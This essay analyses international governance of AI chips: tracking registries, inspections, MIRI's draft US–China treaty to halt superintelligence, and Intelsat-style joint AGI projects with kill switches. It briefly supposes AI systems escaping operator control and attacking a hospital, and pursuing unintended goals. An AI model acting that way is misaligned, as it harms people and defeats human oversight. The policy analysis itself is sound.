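Chipmakers have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. An inspector walking through a fab can learn which machines it uses and in what order, and the fab's records reveal yields, prices and customers' unreleased products. TSMC makes chips for competing companies that rely on it to keep their plans from one another. In a data centre, inspectors might learn how many chips an AI company has and what it is training. If some inspectors came from rival states, companies would also worry about spying.

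A registry can avoid collecting much of this information. Inspectors who count chips after packaging do not need to know the yield, and they can check the memory supply without seeing how the fab prints its circuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that international inspectors examine limited samples of sales data instead of complete records. The inspectors would have to choose large enough samples themselves, or the company could show them only the sales it wanted them to see.

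Location checks based on signal delay reveal little because they show only a chip's general area. Nvidia says that the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers can only read data. The company has made that part open source, so a customer's engineers can examine what it collects, but not what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. An international version would need rules on who may see the data, how long the agency may keep it and how a company could correct an error.

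Physical inspections would be the most expensive part of the system. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors. This would spread the work, but auditors whom exporters choose and pay might be reluctant to report a lucrative client. An international agency could assign the auditors and charge chipmakers a fee per chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose international funding to help countries with few officials of their own.

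Buyers may fear remote control more than inspection. *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into the hardware, so that the system could act against a chip that failed its location check, not just report it. This would help regulators, because a smuggled chip could stop working before anyone found it. But it carries the same risk as Belfield's renewable certificates, since a foreign government, a hacker or a technical fault could switch off computers that a hospital or bank had paid for. A registry does not need this power, and governments would probably agree more easily on one that only reported violations.

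CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency designed it to encrypt communications but included a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS argues that controls on AI chips can avoid secret surveillance by using protected areas of the processor, which can prove a specific fact about the chip's work without revealing the rest. It also concedes that commercial versions of this technology are not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

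A more ambitious design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that checks whether the chip is obeying the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every government can examine it. A factory could still build something different from the published design, so Scher and Thiergart expect that countries may have to evaluate one another's designs and test finished chips for back doors. Nvidia and its Chinese competitors would then have to show foreign experts some of the engineering they most want to protect, though they could limit this by keeping the second processor simple and separate from the AI chip.

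## A proposed US–Chinese agreement that would monitor chip production

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wants to use a chip registry to stop AI from becoming much more capable. This is more ambitious than other possible uses of a registry, such as catching smugglers. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would jointly run the agreement and decide who may buy the machines that make AI chips.

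### Why MIRI wants a halt

The agreement would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. Developers create AI models through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can use those numbers to give it a chosen goal or reliably predict what it will do. MIRI expects a superintelligence built this way to pursue goals that nobody intended, and fears that it would cause human extinction. MIRI concludes that the halt must be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country.

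The draft does not fully defend this view of the danger. MIRI points out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argues that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 would find the plan disproportionate. It is best judged as a plan for governments that already share this view of the danger.

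No country could carry out the proposal alone. If the United States paused, MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore start the agreement and bring in as many others as possible.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and every decision would need the consent of both. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that employs the inspectors, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

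### Limits on training and on private clusters

The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission before the run started. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

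The limits are very low by current standards. MIRI would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Belfield would require companies to notify their government. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times MIRI's limit. MIRI defends the low figure by arguing that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so regulators might discover that a higher limit was too high only after a model had been trained. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

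To enforce the limits, members would have to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision that MIRI assumes, and MIRI expects a developer to achieve about half of that in practice. Sixteen of them therefore manage:

16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

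At this speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and one of 10²⁴ takes two years, so the owner of an undeclared cluster could carry out a small run in secret but would need years to finish a forbidden one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit.

The rule would affect more organisations than this price suggests, because it also limits a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Five of Nvidia's B300 chips together have 1,440 gigabytes. A university with one eight-chip B300 server would therefore have to move it into a monitored facility and use it over the internet. The university would still own the server, and companies could keep large data centres where they are if they let inspectors in.

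Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. MIRI itself expects the largest clusters to come under monitoring on the first day and those of about 100 H100s by day 100, but the smallest only in the second year. A government that missed the deadline might be hiding clusters, or it might just have many small ones to find at places such as universities.

### From the fab to the data centre

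Under the article on chip production, inspectors would begin at the fabs that make processors and high-bandwidth memory. They would follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and shipping to their installation in a declared facility. MIRI also suggests monitoring key supplies such as EUV machines. MIRI considers the task manageable because there are few plants, and because inspectors can distinguish an AI chip from a phone processor by its large memory and specialised circuits.

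A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, though not other products, until the technical body was satisfied with the arrangements. MIRI also considered a ban on all new AI chips, which would make sense if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures did not work. It prefers to let production continue because existing AI models are useful and need hardware. The Council could still cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly.

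The rules on sales differ by product and buyer:

| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, but tracked | Presumed refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consent of every Council member | Presumed refused |
| Other chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only if the technical body authorises and tracks it |

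MIRI treats equipment more strictly than chips because equipment lasts longer. A country that joined, bought the machines for a complete chip industry and then left could keep making chips for many years. Before approving an equipment sale, the Council would therefore consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement.

For China, the rules on chips would be a large improvement. Nvidia's H200 is now the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with American licences. Under the draft, they could presumably buy the latest chips, although not to train larger models. The rules on equipment are much less attractive. They cover domestic sales as well as exports, so a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply SMIC, and Applied Materials would need Chinese consent to supply Intel.

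ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Dutch ministers already object to the MATCH Act because it would let Washington decide about Dutch machines, and the MIRI draft would give Beijing a say too. Taiwan would have even more reason to object. MIRI proposes that Taiwan accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unless the negotiators made an exception, those rules would prevent TSMC from buying new machines for AI chips without approval from China, which claims Taiwan as its territory.

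A small country would have little practical freedom to stay out of the agreement. Non-members would lose more than AI chips, since the third category in the table includes processors for phones and laptops and many of the chips in cars. A non-member might therefore need permission to import components for its car industry. It could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, under monitoring, although MIRI notes that members could end this too. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

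The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. More efficient chips use less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide, and a simpler manufacturing process could remove the chokepoints that monitoring depends on. Nvidia relies on selling a more powerful product every year or two, and TSMC and ASML depend on customers who want finer circuits. A freeze on chip design might cost these companies more than the inspections would.

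### How two rivals would check on each other

Neither country would believe the other's declarations, and MIRI expects each to assume that the other is hiding chips. American officials would worry about smuggled chips, which MIRI estimates at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s in China alone. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Chinese officials would need evidence that none of it was being used for a secret military project.

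Under the draft, inspectors would be stationed at declared facilities with cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the owner's computations to check the owner's records. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. Each would compare this with intelligence from its own satellites and other sources, so neither would have to trust the technical body. Neither government could interfere with the other's surveillance, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

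Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft, cites the START treaties in *The Closing Window* as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. Washington and Moscow let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because missiles had one owner and one purpose, while a data centre may serve thousands of customers. Inspectors have to find out what its chips are computing as well as how many there are.

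Training can be hard to distinguish from running a finished model. One way to separate them is to slow the connections between chips, as Belfield also suggests. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is crude, but it is easy to understand and hard to cheat with an inspector present. It would also end the income from those chips, so Barnett regards it as a last resort. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips would let more chips keep running, but MIRI expects the devices to take two to five years to develop.

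Secret sites would be harder to monitor. A member could request a short-notice inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the building once the Council agreed. But the Council would decide by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, is stricter because such inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop them. Still, a great power can turn inspectors away even when a treaty forbids it, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion.

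Any member with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks and air strikes, without first asking the Council, so a veto would not prevent them. These actions are meant to be a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy. The Council would review them afterwards, but a member that had ordered a strike could veto any finding against itself. MIRI argues that states would act this way in any case and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer. Still, a dispute about one suspicious building could escalate quickly, and the draft gives the two countries few ways to resolve disagreements about the evidence.

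Military data centres are the most likely places for a secret project, and also where governments least want foreigners. MIRI would allow lighter inspections there, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access. This might make the agreement easier to sign, but it would leave the most suspicious sites with fewer inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have not publicly discussed anything like this agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead and meant to stay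 there (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The incident channel is a modest but useful idea. If an AI system escaped its operator's control and attacked a hospital in the other country, a quick call might prevent officials there from treating it as an act of war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. VOA reported that in mid-November the channel was not yet working and communication still depended on direct contact between senior officials.

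US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. He said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng leads for China, and the second round was due on 27 November (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

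Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally on the two countries to keep AI "under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported from the Chinese state news agency. Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

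The two countries are moving further apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents abroad. Bessent said that China was buying few H200s because it wanted its own chip industry, although he thought China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The MIRI draft would reverse both policies by requiring Washington to let China buy advanced chips and Beijing to let Washington veto its equipment purchases.

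MIRI expected smaller steps to come before the full agreement. Its proposed path starts with joint declarations and AI hotlines, continues with confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only later. The incident channel fits an early step on this path. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the two countries can agree to little more than they did at the September summit. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Trump's view that the leading country should not open up to its rival makes cooperation harder on the American side too.

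### How the option could disappear

Even if both governments changed their minds, they might do so too late. Barnett lists several developments that could make it impossible to restrain AI through chips, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

New chips are easier to monitor than chips already sold, as long as only a few fabs can make them. If production spread to many more plants and countries, inspectors would have more sites to watch, and more governments could refuse them access. Barnett thinks such a change would be hard to reverse but does not expect it soon, since new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. He worries more about chips already sold, because even a small share of the world's total could support a large secret training run if untracked.

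Algorithmic progress is faster and almost impossible to undo. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most MIRI would permit. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until the same model takes only 10²² FLOP, and so needs no approval, is:

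t = ln 100 / ln r

At a factor of 3, this is about 4.2 years, and at 60 it is just over one year. By then, sixteen H100s could train the model in a week. Even at the slowest rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, when MIRI published the draft a year ago.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card became sufficient. MIRI would restrict research mainly because capping compute while algorithms improved freely would only delay the result. Techniques for training one model across many separate sites would also weaken the regime, because developers could combine clusters that were each small enough to escape monitoring.

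The release of a dangerous model would be worse still. A leading model can run on only a few chips, and the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte of storage, so inspectors could not confirm that a developer had deleted every copy. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, none seemed able to speed up AI research substantially on its own. Barnett wrote in 2026 that AI companies are racing to automate that research. A model that could do so would undermine the case for this permission, and inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

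Barnett says nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so he recommends acting early. He wants governments to track chips, preserve the concentration of the supply chain and invest in monitoring technology now, without committing to a halt. Much of this is less demanding than the full agreement, and a government that only wanted to catch smugglers could accept it. Preserving the concentration of the supply chain is more demanding, because it requires other countries to give something up.

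### Countries that want their own fabs

Many governments want more chip factories in their own countries. Japan is paying for Rapidus, Germany for the plant in Dresden and the United States for Intel, partly because they fear losing access to Taiwan's fabs in a war or blockade. Barnett recommends export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from reaching additional countries, or at least to limit it to those likely to comply with a future inspection system.

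With this minimum condition, the conflict is smaller than it first appears. Japan and Germany already accept nuclear inspectors and would probably accept chip inspectors too. The Dresden plant makes simpler chips, so it hardly counts as a new supplier of AI chips. Rapidus would become one if it succeeded, but it would still depend on ASML for EUV machines. A few more fabs in cooperative countries would require more inspectors but would leave the chokepoint in place.

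Beijing wants a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, including the machines that make the chips. This goal conflicts with monitoring, because a second supply chain could be monitored only with China's consent. Under the MIRI draft, China could keep its existing fabs in return for inspections, which might work better than export controls if Beijing trusted the Council. Beijing would trust the Council more than most proposed bodies because China would have a veto.

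Countries such as India that hope to enter the industry would be worse off. The Council could refuse them equipment even after they had joined and accepted every inspection. A cap on production would make entry even harder, because each chip from a new fab would have to come out of an existing fab's share. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would probably welcome this arrangement. But permanent dependence on others is also the best reason to want a fab, so a rule designed to preserve concentration may make more governments want to escape it.

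### Two governments deciding for everyone

The agreement would give China half the power, so it would not be a coalition of democracies. MIRI proposes this because a halt without China would fail, and China would not join a body in which American allies could outvote it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 partly for the same reason, and MIRI's proposal takes more account of that history than most proposals for groups of allies do.

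Other members would have very little power. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, where they could speak but not vote. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Any amendment the Council agreed on would bind all members, including those that opposed it. All members would attend a review conference every three years, and each would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but the United States or China could veto the outcome.

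A member that disliked an amendment could leave with 12 months' notice. It would then have to remove its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or destroy them under supervision. For South Korea, this would mean dismantling much of its most important industry. In practice, the countries that make chips could not leave, so once they joined they would have to accept amendments they disliked.

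MIRI argues that the Council's small size lets it change the rules quickly and reflects which countries matter most in AI. MIRI leaves room to add other powerful states or those with particular leverage over the technology. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could insist on seats before they joined, since the agreement could not control chipmaking without them. But each new seat would add another veto and slow the Council down.

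Citizens would have few ways to hold the Council to account. Its members are governments, and the draft creates no assembly or court above them. Most information from inspections would be confidential, although the head of the technical body could publish findings if doing so might reduce the risk of extinction. National parliaments would have some influence, because each member would need laws to restrict its own companies, just as the United States passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once those laws were in place, the Council could change the limits without another vote in the parliaments.

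The restrictions on research would affect individuals most directly. Member countries would have to ban anyone from publishing, teaching or funding work in the prohibited categories. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they were employed. A scientist's own government could supervise the interviews. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to progress at the frontier. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a graduate student who published a cheaper way to train models could be breaking the law.

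The American precedent is nuclear research, where information about weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is also much more widespread than weapons design ever was, and much of it has harmless uses. MIRI calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and would exempt work on specific applications such as drug discovery. But it does not see how to avoid restricting research, because better algorithms quickly make up for less compute.

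MIRI also accepts that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of researchers and the concentration of chips in monitored sites. It argues that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history with almost no public oversight. This is a serious point about how AI companies are governed today, but it does not justify the lack of a court or a published audit. The negotiators could add either without weakening the halt.

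### Who would pay

MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The United States would surrender its technological lead, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse. MIRI considers these drawbacks preferable to a race to superintelligence.

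The benefits lost under a halt would grow every year. Existing models would remain available, but an unknown number of patients might wait longer for treatments that better models would have helped to find. The exemptions for specialised AI would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. The American lead would matter less, because the United States could not use it to build something that China could not. But Trump and many members of Congress value the lead for its own sake.

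Companies that have invested in continued growth would lose money first. Much of the current spending on AI chips is based on the expectation that future models will be larger and more useful. Demand for chips to run existing models would continue, but Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would sell fewer chips than their investors expect. MIRI suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity in monitored facilities, and notes that American law requires compensation when the state takes private property. It proposes no similar remedy for shareholders of a company that is allowed to keep its factories but not to improve its products.

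## Jointly owned AI projects that share control of chips

While MIRI's agreement would stop anyone from building much more capable AI, other proposals would have several countries build it together and jointly own the result. Such a project would need a huge number of chips, so its members would have to agree on who supplies them, where they are located and who can switch them off. The most detailed plan is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run the world's communications satellites.

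### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), made the satellites the joint property of the members. It put the cost at $200 million and gave each member one vote for each percent of the cost it paid. The United States had 61 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, held the American share and managed the system for all the members. It hired other companies to build the satellites. If several bids were equally good, it was supposed to spread the contracts among member countries in proportion to their shares.

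A simple majority settled ordinary questions, so Comsat could win those votes alone, provided that other members with at least 8.5 votes attended the meeting. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes, so Comsat also needed some European support. But if members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do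 essentially all economically useful mental work.)

New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink to make room. At that limit the United States would have had:

61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6

The United States would thus have kept a narrow majority. Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1 per cent, but this is probably an error, because the same reduction would then have left the country with slightly less than half.

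### Why the United States accepted limits, and how Intelsat ended

The United States did not need its partners' technology. Comsat had already ordered the first satellite when governments signed the treaty, and the Europeans decided against threatening to build a rival system because they knew they could not build one. Washington's reasons for seeking partners were mostly political. It was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success, and it hoped to win over developing countries by bringing them telephone and television links. Imposing a system on them would have been poor propaganda. Washington also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephony, would otherwise build a network mainly for rich countries. It needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

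American negotiators got favourable terms quickly by agreeing to make them temporary. They dealt with a small group of countries and finished within two years of the law that created Comsat. The permanent agreements took longer, from 1969 to 1973, and gave the United States less. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, gradually took management away from Comsat and created an assembly in which every country had one vote.

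Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969 and had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost customers to national and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the US government also had less reason to court developing countries. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which called for Intelsat's full privatisation, according to the GAO (2005), Congress's auditor. On 18 July 2001 the members received shares in a new private company that took over Intelsat's assets, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) complained that the law let one country impose its wishes about public share ownership on the other 145. The cap on American votes did not prevent this, presumably because Intelsat needed the American market.

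ITSO, a treaty organisation with 149 member states, still checks that the private company Intelsat serves all countries without discrimination. Intelsat also pays ITSO's costs, but ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) reports that the company ignored the agreed way of calculating the payments and paid less than the budget member states had approved. ITSO went to arbitration in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a final ruling, and ITSO still owes money to the member states that kept it running. It now hopes for a better relationship with SES, the satellite company that agreed in 2024 to buy Intelsat, and proposes to act less as a supervisor and more as a partner. An agency that inspected chip factories could be equally weak if it had to negotiate its budget with TSMC or Nvidia. A fee per chip would avoid this only if governments set and collected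 it.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 MacAskill drew on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty. He is tentative about the idea and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would give a group of democracies a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, so that they could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. It would also prevent any one country from controlling the resulting AGI.

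The nine founders would include the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their importance to the chip supply chain. Other countries and large companies could join later. Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Belfield's threshold for notifying a government. The organisation would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

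Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeded.

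MacAskill does not specify how many founders it would take to use the kill switches. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the entire project. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto any use of the switches against itself. Splitting the encrypted model protects it only in storage, because the model must be decrypted to run, and half of the chips running it would be in the United States.

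The ownership would be as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only for countries |

A country would be in good standing if it did not train very large models without permission and did not attack members. Members would pay in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders would together pay $150 billion of that, an average of about $19 billion each for less than 2 per cent of the equity.

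### Would the voting rule restrain the United States?

The United States could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority of the votes, which it would hold. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting the principles it must follow and deciding when to release a model.

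The first of these conditions might not restrain the United States at all. Suppose that companies and individuals, who get no votes, buy the whole 23 per cent, or that nobody buys it. Suppose also that the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes, and that only equity with votes counts towards the total. There would then be 77 votes, and the American share would be:

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

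This is just over two-thirds. If the 10 per cent carried no votes, the total would be 67 and the American share almost 78 per cent.

A modest purchase by other countries could end the United States' two-thirds majority, which it holds only while the total is no more than 78 votes. If the 10 per cent carries votes, the United States would need support once other countries bought a little more than one of the 23 percentage points. Even if they bought all 23, it would need fewer than 15 votes from other members. Because the equity would go on sale in stages, American dominance would probably be greatest at the start, when members chose the company and wrote the principles.

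The real restraint is therefore the founders' separate vote. A major decision would need the votes of six founders, so any four could block it. The Five Eyes countries would have only five votes and would need at least one of the four chip-supplying founders to join them. The other founders could not outvote the United States either, because they could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

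However, this condition appears only in the main part of Forethought's proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires just two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including changes to the treaty. If governments signed that version and the assumptions above held, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. Intelsat's founders had a safer rule that required a margin beyond the largest member's votes, so the United States always needed partners for the decisions on the list, however many shares went unsold.

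### What chip suppliers could demand

The United States depends on its allies for AI chips, as it never did for satellites. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could threaten to withhold chips or EUV machines, or to supply China instead. They could also offer the project first access to new chips, or even exclusive access to the most advanced ones. He concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the terms would still leave the United States in charge of most decisions.

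The dispute over ASML suggests that this leverage is hard to use, because Washington could retaliate through trade or defence. Withholding supplies would also work slowly, because American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Forethought's Intelsat report points out that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the United States had enough chips to develop AGI, or a sufficient chip industry of its own. The suppliers therefore have more to gain from bargaining early, although American leaders may see little reason to share anything at that stage.

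Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet it would not be a founder. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei" and buy equity with votes, but it would have no say in the founders' vote, no kill switch and none of the project's data centres. The project would still want TSMC to expand production and refuse customers in countries that were not in good standing. Taiwan's government might reasonably ask why it should accept these duties while Germany, which supplies optics and lasers for ASML's machines, gets a founder's rights. Beijing also seems unlikely to join a project with an American majority merely because Taiwan had a lower rank.

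MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but says it may be the only feasible way to have any international control. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people. Half of the 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, India would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity and Kenya 0.06 per cent. Both would be entitled to a share of the profits, which could be large, but neither would get a seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have one.

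Non-members might also lose access to chips. The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips, "e.g. H100s or better", among the benefits of membership. On a literal reading, a Kenyan university could not buy an H100 unless Kenya joined, even if the country had obeyed every rule. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, would exempt small purchases.

### Three alternatives

Other proposals would share control more loosely or among different countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, calls for the United States to lead a network of democracies that build data centres. *Open Global Investment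 as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who votes | Where the clusters stand | Effect on chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and companies | States, by equity, and founders on major decisions | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Suppliers commit chips to the project |
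| Bridge-power partnership | Member states, in money or in kind | Founding members would decide | A few core sites and national computers in member countries | Members keep buying American chips |
| Compute coalition | Mostly private companies | No voting body | Across allied democracies | Members get easier access to exports |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Shareholders, by class of share | Host country, with some abroad | Host government may restrict rivals' chips |

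The four proposals would share computing capacity, AI models or profits, but none would put fabs under shared control. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would keep their present owners.

#### A partnership of bridge powers

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial AI talent and computing capacity but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries must now either depend on American or Chinese AI, which its owners could restrict, or use less of it and fall behind. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, suggests that these countries could pool their resources to train a competitive model, which each could then run on its own computers.

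The partnership would still be far smaller than its competitors. By the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1.08 million for the United States. The blueprint estimates that by 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion and a single training run $6.6 billion, and suggests that better algorithms and a narrower focus could make up for having less money. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people born abroad who now work for American companies and may not want to leave.

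The blueprint expects much of its computing capacity to come from the EU's planned "Gigafactories", five data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each. It expected them by 2027, but in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction had not begun and that the European Commission had delayed its formal call for proposals. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by the end of 2025. Companies should be able to overtake a partnership that depends on such slow public projects fairly easily.

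#### A coalition without a constitution

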